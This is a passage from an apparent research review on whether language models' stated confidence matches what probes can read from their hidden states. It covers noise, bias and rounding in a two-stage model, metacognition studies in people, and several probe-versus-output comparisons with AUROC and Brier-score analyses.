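The effect of rounding depends on where the cutoffs between values fall. A model that reports "known" when $r$ is above zero and "not known" otherwise keeps its margin of 2.06 (with $s_2 = 0.75$ and no bias), because this rounding never moves a report across the boundary. The rounding removes only the distance from the boundary, so questions at 0.1 and at 5 can get the same reply.

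A cut in the wrong place does more damage. If the model replies 90 whenever $r$ is above −2 and 60 otherwise, it gives a 90 to a question one unit below the boundary 79 per cent of the time, and the margin on the unknown side grows to 4.06. A bias of 2 would have the same effect on a finely graded report, but one could subtract the bias from that report. After rounding, the replies of 90 include questions from both sides of the boundary, and relabelling the replies cannot separate them.

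With three values, questions near the boundary mostly get the middle one. The next table puts the cuts at −2 and 2.

| Distance $x$ | "Unknown" | "Unsure" | "Known" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 89.0% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 78.0% | 21.2% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 21.2% | 78.8% |

The model now outputs "known" 95 per cent of the time only at a distance of 4.06, so its margin has nearly doubled by the definition used here. But it rarely puts a question on the wrong side. For someone who can look up the unsure cases, this report may be more useful than the one with the smaller margin.

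Real models round their confidence reports heavily. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values, and its three most common values made up 78 to 92 per cent of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68 per cent of questions and got 79 per cent of those right. Habits with numbers seem to have a lot of influence on which values the models choose. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the replies stayed close to the top instead of spreading out over the new range.

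### What information theory guarantees

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A theorem called the data-processing inequality states that if a report depends on $x$ only through the hidden state, then

$$I(x; r) \le I(x; h)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information. The reason is that anyone who has $h$ can produce an equivalent report by adding the same bias, noise and rounding. Whatever they could learn from the report, they could already have learned from the hidden state.

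In the two-stage model, if the distances in a set of questions are normally distributed around the boundary with a standard deviation of 2, the hidden state carries 1.16 bits about $x$, while the report carries 0.92 bits with $s_2 = 0.75$ and 0.79 bits with $s_2 = 1$. A constant bias doesn't change these figures. Rounding the report to two values limits it to one bit, however small the noise is.

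Dai and Wang's figures show how tight such a limit can be. Using all 101 values equally often would give 6.66 bits, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies contained 0.95 bits. In principle, this is enough to mark every answer as right or wrong, which takes at most one bit, but it leaves almost no capacity to report how far each question lies from the boundary.

The results in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* fit this picture. Probes on Gemma 3 27B's hidden state just before its answer accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in its stated confidence and 58 per cent of the variation in the calibrated probability of its chosen answer. Adding either score to a prediction of the other from the hidden state improved that prediction by less than 0.3 percentage points. Both scores therefore seem to partly reflect something the hidden state already contains. The inequality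 does not strictly apply to the stated confidence, because the model gave it in a separate run in which it also read its own answer.

### Why a linear probe can still lose

The guarantee applies to everything in the model that the report draws on. A linear probe reads a single vector, while the layers that produce a report can use the hidden states at every earlier token. The guarantee holds for one vector only at the final layer and the last position before the report, because only that vector fully determines the probabilities of the report's first token. A probe anywhere else may miss information that the report uses. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues could account for about a fifth of the variation in stated confidence from the position just before the answer, far less than from the line break just after it.

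Fitting a probe also introduces error. Kale trained each probe on about 1,080 questions, but probes often have thousands of weights, and a different sample of questions would have given different weights. If fitting adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the probe's margin in the two-stage model is 2.33. A report with $s_2 = 0.75$ then has a smaller margin, 2.06, even though it carries less information than the hidden state.

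More training data would not help a linear probe if the hidden state encodes the information nonlinearly. Suppose a model knows an answer exactly when two numbers in its hidden state have the same sign, all four combinations of signs are equally common, and the numbers are always equal in magnitude. The two numbers fully determine whether the model knows the answer, but every weighted sum of them has an AUROC of 0.5. A later layer could compute whether the signs match and make the result available for the report.

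*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports a probe that did no better than the model's own output. The probe for correctness reached an AUROC of 0.59 at the best layer, while the probability of the chosen answer, which the model computes at the same position, reached 0.62. The difference is small and may be due to chance.

Reasoning before a report widens the gap between what one vector holds and what the report can use, because the model computes new hidden states as it writes and a probe applied beforehand cannot read them. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared stated confidence with the calibrated probability of the answer (a query). In four models that answered directly, the answer probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.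 In reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. Kumaran's explanation is that these models' uncertainty is spread over the whole course of reasoning, so the probability of a single answer token captures only part of it. A probe on a single vector could miss the rest for the same reason, though Kumaran did not compare probes with reports in the reasoning models.

### Metacognitive noise in people

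Psychologists who study confidence use nearly the same model and call the second error metacognitive noise. In a typical experiment, a person judges whether a faint pattern tilts left or right and then rates their confidence. *Measuring metacognitive performance* simulates such an observer in two stages. A normally distributed error affects what the observer perceives. The observer uses this perception to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, and a second error then affects only the confidence rating.

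Researchers disagree about where the second error arises. *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making* adds it to the evidence after the choice and before the rating. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* places it in the cut-offs between ratings, which shift from trial to trial. That study also applied the same model to choices, using cues about expectations and rewards to move the cut-off between the two answers. It found a similar amount of noise there. If this holds more widely, the noise comes from applying an unsteady cut-off and is not specific to judging one's own mind. That would fit Dutant's rule, under which only the size of the error matters, better than it would fit a margin required for every act of self-knowledge.

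Bias is common in people too. In an experiment with 2,800 trials per person, *Metacognitive Information Theory* describes one person whose ratings were nearly always low and another whose ratings were nearly always high. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* distinguishes a bias that shifts the evidence from one that stretches it. In the two-stage model, only a shift changes the margin. Doubling every value of $r$ would make a language model's reports seem far too confident without moving any of them across the boundary.

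Researchers usually measure the second stage with the ratio meta-$d'$/$d'$. Here $d'$ is how well a person's choices separate the two kinds of pattern, and meta-$d'$ is the value of $d'$ that would explain their confidence ratings if there were no metacognitive noise. The nearest equivalent in the two-stage model is $s_1 / \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$, which is 0.8 for $s_2 = 0.75$ and 0.71 for $s_2 = 1$. Meta-$d'$/$d'$ can also exceed 1. *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition* attributes low ratios to a noisy reading of the evidence or to fading memory, and high ones to evidence that arrives after the choice. A language model that keeps reasoning after its first answer could have a higher ratio for the same reason. Noise lowers the ratio and late evidence raises it, so a ratio near 1 may conceal both. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence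 rating data* estimates the two effects separately.

The ratio is harder to apply to language models. Dai and Wang found that it was higher on a scale of 0 to 20 than on the usual 0 to 100 for every model they tested. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, it was 0.89 compared with 0.82. But Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, objects that $d'$ requires a choice between two alternatives, which open questions do not offer. If a researcher calculates both parts of the ratio from the same table of confidence and correctness, the result stays near 1 however well confidence tracks correctness. Dai and Wang also derive $d'$ from stated confidence, so the objection seems to apply to their ratios. Their result does not depend entirely on the ratio, though, because meta-$d'$ also rose, from 1.84 to 1.92 for GPT-5.2.

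### Measuring each part

To separate the faults in a real model, a researcher first needs an independent measure of $x$, such as the proportion of sampled answers that are correct.

| Part of the model | Measurement |
|---|---|
| State noise $s_1$ | Spread of the best available reading of the hidden state among questions at the same distance |
| Random report noise | Spread of repeated reports from the same hidden state |
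| Systematic report noise | Differences in average report between questions with the same reading of the hidden state |
| Bias $b$ | Distance from the boundary at which half the reports fall on each side |
| Rounding | Number of values in use and the distances at which the model switches between them |

Reports alone are not enough to separate the two kinds of noise. A total standard deviation of 1.25 could come from $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 0.75$, or from $s_1 = 0.75$ and $s_2 = 1$. In experiments on people, the participant's choice gives a separate measure of the first stage, and a probe can do the same for a language model. But a probe gives only an upper limit on $s_1$, since a better probe might come closer to the hidden state's true margin. Errors in measuring $x$, such as the sampling error near the boundary, also look like noise in both the probe's readings and the reports.

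Repeating the report reveals only the random part of $s_2$, and Kumaran's results suggest that there is also a systematic part. Kumaran removed what stated confidence shared with the probability of the answer and tested the remainder in eight combinations of model and dataset. The remainder predicted whether the model would later keep or withdraw its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether the answer was correct (0.49). If the probability of the answer captures most of the evidence about correctness, as Kumaran argues, then part of what looks like noise in a report is a readiness to commit to an answer. This readiness widens the margin for correctness like any other error, and averaging repeated reports would not remove it.

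An average AUROC cannot replace these measurements because it depends on which questions are in the test. Take a report with a total standard deviation of 1.25 and a margin of 2.06. If half the questions lie 5 units above the boundary and half lie 5 units below, its AUROC for telling the two groups apart is almost exactly 1. If they lie half a unit above and below, its AUROC is 0.71. A much worse report, with a standard deviation of 3 and a margin of 4.93, has an AUROC of 0.99 on the questions 5 units away. AUROC also doesn't detect bias, and stays the same even when bias changes the first report's margins to 1.06 and 3.06.

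This problem appears in real data. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged which of two patches had more contrast, the difference between its scores for the two answers predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.907. The size of the contrast difference alone, which can be measured without examining the model, reached 0.864. Kumaran and colleagues therefore also compared trials of similar difficulty and found that the model's scores still helped predict which answers were right.

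The noise may also differ between the two sides of the boundary, although the two-stage model assumes it is the same. In four open models, Cacioli compared how widely the average log-probability of the answer's tokens varied among wrong answers and among right ones. The ratio of the two spreads ranged from 0.78 to 1.18 across the models. Part of the difference in spread may come from the mix of questions. But unequal noise would give a model different margins on the two sides even without bias, and AUROC would not reveal this.

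ECE does respond to bias, but it can be low just because a report stays near the average success rate, as with the recalibrated confidences of Ghosh and colleagues. Decomposing the Brier score (the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome) would show when this happens, but the result would still average over questions at every distance.

Finding the margin itself means grouping questions by distance and finding the distance at which 95 per cent of readings fall on the right side. This takes a lot of data, because if 95 of 100 questions at some distance come out right, the true rate could be from about 89 to 98 per cent. At $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 0.75$, the hidden state is right 95 per cent of the time at a distance of 1.645 and the report is right 91 per cent of the time, so a hundred questions at that distance would often be too few to show the difference.

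## Truth: where probes and model answers disagree

We can roughly test whether a probe works closer to the boundary than a model's output by looking at the questions where they disagree. If one of them is nearly undecided on most of those questions, the disagreement lies near the boundary, but if both are confident, it comes from something else.

Liu and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 with two older models, GPT2-XL from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021. They used three datasets. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions from web searches, SciQ has science exam questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and CREAK has short factual claims that are either true or false. For the query, they took the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers and rescaled them to add up to 1. For the probe, they gave the model a question and an answer, and trained a linear classifier on the last hidden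 state in the final layer to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Neither reading is a verbal self-report, so any advantage the probe has arises before the model puts a state into words. The table gives the percentage of questions each method got right. The last column gives the accuracy of a weighted average of the two readings.

| Questions | Model | Query | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
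| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | No gain |
| | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | No gain |
| | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe's lead is largest on CREAK, but the queries there did hardly better than guessing. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt wording per experiment and think a better one would probably have changed the results, especially on CREAK. The BoolQ scores are also suspicious, because both models' queries got exactly 61.8 per cent right, which could happen if each model gave the same answer to nearly every question. A probe with 99 per cent of its weights set to zero still got 62 per cent. Both methods clearly work only on SciQ, where the probe leads by 2.7 points for one model and 4.5 for the other.

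### How sure each method was

Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by the probability that the probe and the model's output each gave to the correct answer, with cut-offs at one third and two thirds. Suppose the correct answer is "no" and the output gives it a probability of 0.1. If the probe gives it 0.5, they call the disagreement confabulation, because the output is confidently wrong and the probe is undecided. If the probe gives it 0.9, they call the disagreement deception, although they make no claim about the model's intentions. In the third kind, heterogeneity, one method is confidently right and the other is undecided, and which method does better varies by question.

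Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity, meaning at least one method was undecided. On BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions were rare, and the query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had many confident contradictions, and it also had many cases in which the probe was wrong and the query right.

Liu and colleagues conclude that much of the probe's lead comes from better calibration on uncertain answers. GPT-J's probe scores were well calibrated, while its query probabilities were calibrated reasonably well on SciQ and poorly on the other two sets. When the hidden state contains little evidence either way, the probe tends to return a score near 0.5, but the query may still return 0.9.

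This doesn't give the probe a smaller margin for error. When a well-calibrated probe returns 0.52, it is right about half the time, far below the 95 per cent that the two-stage model requires. The probe's advantage is that someone who sees 0.52 knows to look the answer up, while someone who sees 0.9 from the query does not. The probe behaves like Dokic's monitor, which produces no feeling of certainty near the boundary.

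Calibration can't fully explain the difference in accuracy either. With two possible answers, making the probabilities less extreme doesn't change which one is more probable. Accuracy improves only if the correction moves some probabilities across 0.5, as it would if the model leaned towards "true" regardless of the claim. Such a lean, which counts as a bias in the two-stage model, could produce a score close to 50 per cent on CREAK, and a probe fitted to labelled claims would remove it.

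Liu and colleagues also had no independent measure of how close each question was to the boundary. An inconclusive probe result may therefore mean that the question is borderline or that the probe is weak.

The gains from combining the two methods suggest that the probe misses some of the information the query depends on, since averaging in the query should add little if the probe already captured all of it. Liu and colleagues infer that the models encode some of the information nonlinearly. Some of the gains may also arise because the query depends on the model's state before the answer, while the probe depends on its state after the answer.

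They then trained GPT2-XL itself on correct question-and-answer pairs, so that its output, like the probe, had learned from labelled examples. The trained model's answers were 6.9 per cent more accurate than the probe of the original model on SciQ and 4.0 per cent more accurate on CREAK, while the probe was still 1.7 per cent more accurate on BoolQ. On two of the three datasets, the probe was more accurate only when the model's output had not been trained this way.

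### Misconceptions and ordinary questions

Probes on newer models have much larger leads, but only on certain questions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Their main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions with correct and incorrect answers. The model read a question and an answer supplied by the researchers, and the probe predicted from the last hidden state whether the answer was correct. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97.

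For four of the models, the study compared the probe with three measures based on the output. P(True) comes from asking the model whether its own answer is true. Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. For semantic entropy, the model answers the question five times and a second model groups the answers by meaning. The score rises as the answers spread more evenly across the groups.

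| AUROC on TruthfulQA | GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Token entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Probe | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

None of these measures is a verbal self-report. Cho and colleagues list a stated confidence from 1 to 10 among their baselines but give no result for it.

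The lead almost disappears on ordinary questions. Cho and colleagues tested Qwen2-7B on SciQ, on fact-checking claims from FEVER, and on everyday knowledge from CommonsenseQA. This time they read the hidden state with a method even simpler than a probe. They averaged the hidden states for correct answers, did the same for incorrect answers, and checked which average a new state was closer to.

| AUROC for Qwen2-7B | TruthfulQA | SciQ | FEVER | CommonsenseQA |
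|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.477 | 0.952 | 0.931 | 0.925 |
| Distance to the two averages | 0.929 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.914 |

P(True) scored 0.64 for this model on TruthfulQA in the first comparison and 0.48 in the second, so it depends noticeably on the set-up.

TruthfulQA is different because its creators picked questions that tend to draw confident wrong answers. A model that has learned a misconception gives it a high probability, so every measure based on the output reflects the misconception. In the two-stage model, this would be a bias that varies from answer to answer, since a constant bias would not affect the AUROC. If the gap came from random noise between the hidden state and the output, it should have appeared on the ordinary questions too.

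The probes may not detect truth in general. When Cho and colleagues trained them on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on SciQ, FEVER and CommonsenseQA, the average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. On HaluEval, which adds a passage of text to each question, the probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, worse than chance. Yet a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones in each dataset, but along different directions. Training on several datasets at once raised the average AUROC on an unseen dataset to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five newer models, though it hardly helped the GPT-2 models. A probe's margin for error therefore applies to a particular kind of question, and a probe that is precise on one kind may be useless on another.

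The reading based on two averages needs few labelled examples. On Qwen2-7B it reached an AUROC of 0.64 with 10 labelled answers, 0.87 with 100 and 0.91 with 400. The AUROC also gives a rough estimate of how often a good reading fails. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.93 puts the centre of each curve about one standard deviation from the midpoint between them, so about 15 per cent of answers fall on the wrong side of that midpoint.

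All these scores are for supplied answers, whereas a verbal self-report is usually about the model's own answer. The reading is much worse for the model's own answers. On CommonsenseQA, the AUROC was 0.957 for supplied answers and 0.688 for answers Qwen2-7B chose itself. A margin for error could explain part of the drop. Many supplied wrong answers are ones the model would never give, so they are easy to reject. The wrong answers it chooses are the ones it gives the highest probability, so they probably lie closer to the boundary. Cho and colleagues do not test this explanation, and other differences between reading an answer and producing one may contribute.

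### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe trained only on true and false statements has no place for a statement about which the model has no information. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that probes need a third class. They define the classes by how much support a statement $\phi$ or its denial $\neg\phi$ gets from $K$, the information the model has retained from training:

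$$\text{true: } P(\phi \mid K) \ge \zeta \qquad\qquad \text{false: } P(\neg\phi \mid K) \ge \xi$$

Here $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are thresholds, and a statement that reaches neither is neither true nor false for the model. A reading may therefore need a margin at each of the two boundaries. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also do not assume that the two probabilities add up to 1. A model may have no support for a claim about an unknown town or for its denial. On a single scale from false to true, that claim could look the same as one with strong evidence on both sides.

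The researchers tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They made up names to create statements that no model could have learned about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They also let ordinary two-class probes abstain by using conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to return a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate. They counted a statement as "neither" unless the set contained exactly one label.

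The two-class probes still often classified the made-up statements as true or false with high confidence. Their training had not determined where a statement about an unknown city should fall, so it could fall far from the dividing line. This makes it risky to treat a probe's score as a measure of distance from the boundary. These probes gave high scores even to statements about which the model had no information, so a high score may not mean that a statement lies well outside the margin for error. Scores in the middle are ambiguous too. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a score of 0.5 may mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot classify the statement.

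Probes trained on all three classes did much better. The best probe, which also transferred best to other subjects, examined every token instead of just the last one, because a statement such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia" has no truth value until its final word. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were nearly independent rather than opposite, scoring 1.93 on a measure that is 1 when two directions lie on a single line and 2 when they are fully independent. The single scale in the two-stage model is therefore a simplification, at least for truth.

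The models' own answers had a different fault. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad asked the models to classify the statements in a multiple-choice question, the models tended to overuse one option. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often. Asking the models still worked better than the two-class probes in some settings. The three-class probes beat both, but unlike the models, they were trained on labelled examples of the third class.

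These results do not show what happens near the boundary between true and false. A statement about a made-up city is not a borderline case, and a probe may only need to detect that the name is unfamiliar. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call for tests on ambiguous and context-dependent facts.

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Williamson's idea that knowledge has to survive in close cases. The researchers tested how easily 21 models stop accepting true statements. They used made-up statements and fictional ones that the models had probably met in training, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." In one version of the test, they relabelled some of these statements as true and retrained a probe. In the other, they put a hundred of them before a real fact and asked the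 model whether the fact was true, false or neither. Made-up statements generally reduced acceptance of true statements more than fictional ones did, especially in the prompted answers. The models often rejected more than half of the true statements they had accepted before.

It is doubtful that a prompt with a hundred statements about invented places is a close case. If it is, many of the truths these models accept would not count as knowledge. The experiment also can't show that hidden states are more stable than answers, because the probe version keeps the hidden states fixed and changes only the training labels, while in the prompted version the model computes new hidden states that depend on the added text.

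### A target with degrees

Borderline cases are easier to find when the target comes in degrees. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) studies one such target, the strength of the evidence for a medical claim. It uses 45,134 short claims from public sources, of which 20,611 are graded high, moderate, low or very low. For each of 22 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, Tayebi Arasteh trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of the claim and also asked the model to name the grade. The model's reply is a graded judgement in words, but it is about the claim rather than the model's own state, so it is not strictly a self-report.

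The table shows median results. The last row is calculated from the test set, in which 1,501 of the 3,093 claims have the grade "low".

| Reading | Correct grades | Rank correlation with the true grade |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 47.1% | 0.34 |
| Stated grade, no examples in the prompt | 22.2% | −0.03 |
| Stated grade, eight examples in the prompt | 21.8% | 0.08 |
| Always answering "low" | 48.5% | None |

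Tayebi Arasteh compares the accuracies with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. But the grades are not equally common, and always answering "low" would have been right slightly more often than the median probe. In the test without examples, the study excluded six models that did not follow the format or gave the same grade more than 80 per cent of the time. This rule would have excluded a model that always answered "low", even though such a model would have scored higher than most of the probes.

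The rank correlations are better evidence. The probes ranked the claims very roughly in order, while the models' stated grades had almost no relation to the true grades. If the models only needed a second margin, they might confuse "moderate" with "low" but should still separate "high" from "very low". A correlation near zero suggests that their stated grades don't reliably separate claims, however far apart the true grades are. Adding examples to the prompt mainly changed which labels the models favoured. On claims graded "high", the probe was ahead by 50.6 points without examples and behind by 19.7 points with them, though only 77 test claims had that grade.

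The probe and the model also had different targets. About 96 per cent of the graded claims come from Trialstreamer, a database of clinical trials. Tayebi Arasteh ranked these trials by their risk of bias and divided them into three bands, graded "moderate" at the top, then "low" and "very low". Because the boundaries between grades are percentiles, two trials on either side of a boundary may be almost equally good. The probe could learn the bands from 14,425 labelled claims, while a model that had to name the grade had at most eight examples. The model was also wrong whenever it called one of these trials "high", because no band had that grade. Tayebi Arasteh accepts that better prompts or a little training might narrow the gap.

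The probes largely pick up vocabulary. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and letter sequences had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with a median of 0.72 for the probes, and adding the hidden states to it did not help for any model. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the probes on two grading systems and tested them on a third, their AUROC fell to 0.52. They also worked best on the smallest model, which would be surprising if they were detecting medical knowledge. A model's hidden states contain information about the words it has just processed. A probe can use that information to recover a grade even if nothing in the model represents the strength of the evidence, in which case the model has no such state to report.

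The study also shows that a probe for another property can easily be mistaken for a probe for truth. Across the whole collection, the direction for evidence grade predicted whether a claim was true with an AUROC of 0.84, because well-supported claims are more often labelled true or false consistently. On a smaller set in which grade and truth were unrelated, the AUROC was 0.50. The probe still predicted grade almost perfectly on that set, but probably because claims with different grades came from different sources, so this result is weak evidence that models represent the two properties separately.

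Tayebi Arasteh shifted the hidden states of six models along the grade direction to test whether it affects what they say. The models' stated certainty changed no more than it did when the shifts were in random directions. Cho and colleagues did find an effect when they shifted Qwen2-7B's hidden states along their correctness direction. Shifting one way raised the model's error rate on TruthfulQA from 56 to 61 per cent, and shifting the other way lowered it to 52 per cent, while random directions made almost no difference. Cho and colleagues' probe therefore seems to detect something that influences the model's answers, but there is no sign that the clinical probe does.

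## How well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

Most of the comparisons on truth are between a probe and a query, but Ghosh and colleagues tested verbal self-reports directly, alongside a probe and sampling agreement. They ran five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six question sets: well-known and obscure facts from PopQA, difficult short-answer facts from SimpleQA, school arithmetic from GSM8K, and easier and harder problems from MATH. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set had 500 questions.

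They set their predictions and pass marks in advance, expecting sampling agreement to have the lowest ECE and stated confidence the highest. The prediction failed because the three ECEs were between 0.036 and 0.043, too close together to rank. But readings with the same ECE can differ greatly in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score, the average squared gap between score and outcome, is lower for better readings and splits into three parts. To find them, one sorts the $N$ answers into bins by score. Bin $k$ holds $n_k$ answers with an average score of $\bar p_k$, and a fraction $\bar y_k$ of them are right. If $\bar y$ is the fraction right overall, then

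$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar p_k - \bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar y_k - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the calibration error, so a low value is good. Resolution measures how far the bins' success rates lie from the overall rate, so a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the share of answers that are right. The formula is exact if all the scores within each bin are equal, and approximate otherwise.

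The two invented scores from the opening section each divide 100 answers into two groups of 50. Score A gave the groups 0.60 and 0.40, which matched their actual accuracy. Its reliability is 0, its resolution is 0.01 and the uncertainty is 0.25, so its Brier score is 0.24. Score B gave 0.99 to a group that was 90 per cent right and 0.70 to a group that was 10 per cent right. Its reliability is 0.184 and its resolution is 0.16, so its Brier score is worse, at 0.274. Relabelling Score B's values as 0.90 and 0.10 removes the reliability term and lowers its Brier score to 0.09, but no relabelling improves Score A.

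The split therefore separates the errors recalibration can repair from those it can't. In the two-stage model, a constant bias adds to the reliability term. Noise and rounding lower resolution by putting answers with different chances of being right into the same bin.

Ghosh and colleagues had all three readings for 842 test questions, from ten of the 30 combinations.

| Reading | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
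|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

The models got 28.15 per cent of these questions right, so the uncertainty is 0.2815 × 0.7185 = 0.2023. For stated confidence, 0.0017 − 0.0316 + 0.2023 gives 0.1724, slightly more than the reported 0.1713 because the scores within a bin vary a little.

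Resolution is an average of squared distances, so its square root gives the typical distance between a group's success rate and the overall average of 28 per cent. That distance was about 18 percentage points with stated confidence, 23 with the probe and 25 with sampling agreement. Sampling agreement has twice the resolution of stated confidence, but it spreads the groups only 1.4 times as far apart.

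Stated confidence had the lowest ECE because Ghosh and colleagues had recalibrated every reading, separately for each model and question set, and recalibration pulls an uninformative reading towards the average success rate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the reading is always equal to the overall accuracy and has an ECE of zero. Sampling agreement separates right answers from wrong ones best, but it has larger calibration errors because ten samples often all agree or nearly so, which produces extreme scores.

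After this recalibration, the probe's Brier score is still 0.019 lower than that of stated confidence. Removing the remaining reliability error would close less than 0.002 of that gap, so the rest must come from noise or rounding, and the figures don't show how much each contributes. Stated confidence in this comparison was limited to five labels, which rounds it, and the choice of label may also vary between equally hard questions, which would add noise.

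The true gap on a single set of questions may be larger. The ten combinations differ in difficulty, and recalibrating each one separately gives even a useless reading some resolution, because its values then match the average success rate of each combination. Stated confidence and the probe correlated at only 0.086 before recalibration and at 0.83 afterwards. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the higher correlation mostly to differences in difficulty between combinations. These differences add resolution to all three readings, so the ratio between them would probably grow without that addition. The probe was also trained to predict disagreement among samples, and one trained on correctness might have separated right answers from wrong ones better.

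### Changing the wording

If stated confidence depended mainly on how someone asks for it, it would be a poor measure of any internal state. Ghosh and colleagues required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between their three ways of asking (a number, a label, and a choice to answer or pass), but the highest they obtained was 0.25. The version of the 7-billion-parameter model that was not trained to follow instructions used essentially two labels, "certain" and "no idea", on all six sets of questions, so the researchers had to exclude its reports.

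Rounding explains part of the low correlation. About seven in eight of the numerical reports were 90 or higher, so their ranking depends on small habits, such as preferring 95 to 92, and can't correlate strongly with any other measure. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that the three prompts draw on three different internal states.

Smaller changes in wording have smaller effects, at least in stronger models. *Look It Up* (2025), a study of web search in language models, reports correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the answers GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet gave to two nearly equivalent requests for a confidence between 0 and 1, on 100 questions. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence had an average robustness score of 0.986 when the prompt for the answer changed and 0.913 when the prompt for the confidence changed. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less stable,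 especially when they had to choose among verbal expressions, which fits the results for the small Qwen2.5 models.

Changing the prompt can also change the answer, so a difference in stated confidence may come from the new answer rather than the new wording. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out that most studies of wording have this problem. It also cites a finding that a chat model is more confident in an answer it gave itself than in the same answer attributed to the user. In the two-stage model, such effects are systematic report noise if they vary from question to question. Recalibrating each wording separately would correct its average confidence, but would not make the questions rank in the same order under both wordings.

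### What a count of words can predict

Probes also have a weakness. For each combination, Ghosh and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict, as the probe did, whether the model's sampled answers would disagree. This classifier never used the model. Its only input was the words of the question, weighted by how often they occur in it and how rare they are elsewhere.

They looked for the earliest layer at which a probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.65 and stayed there at the next depth tested. For factual questions, this was usually the first or second layer. In nine of the eleven usable combinations for factual recall, the probe at that layer did no better than the word classifier. On obscure PopQA questions, for example, the probe for the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model scored 0.697 and the word classifier 0.788. The model has had little chance to retrieve facts by an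 early layer, so the probe there may only detect the type of question.

Later layers did better. At its best layer, the probe beat the word classifier in all eleven combinations, by about 0.07 on average. Part of this lead comes from choosing the best of 21 layers on about a hundred questions. On school arithmetic, the words of a question predicted little, with AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.63, while the best probes reached 0.68 to 0.75.

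*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) finds a similar pattern in reasoning. Its confidence probes had AUROCs of 0.81 on both the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier that used only features of the text. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by about 0.04, so the probe added some information, but the text features alone could achieve most of its performance.

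A probe can separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, even if it reads nothing that the model failed to report. For instance, it can learn that the model tends to answer wrongly when a name is obscure.

### A gap made of bias

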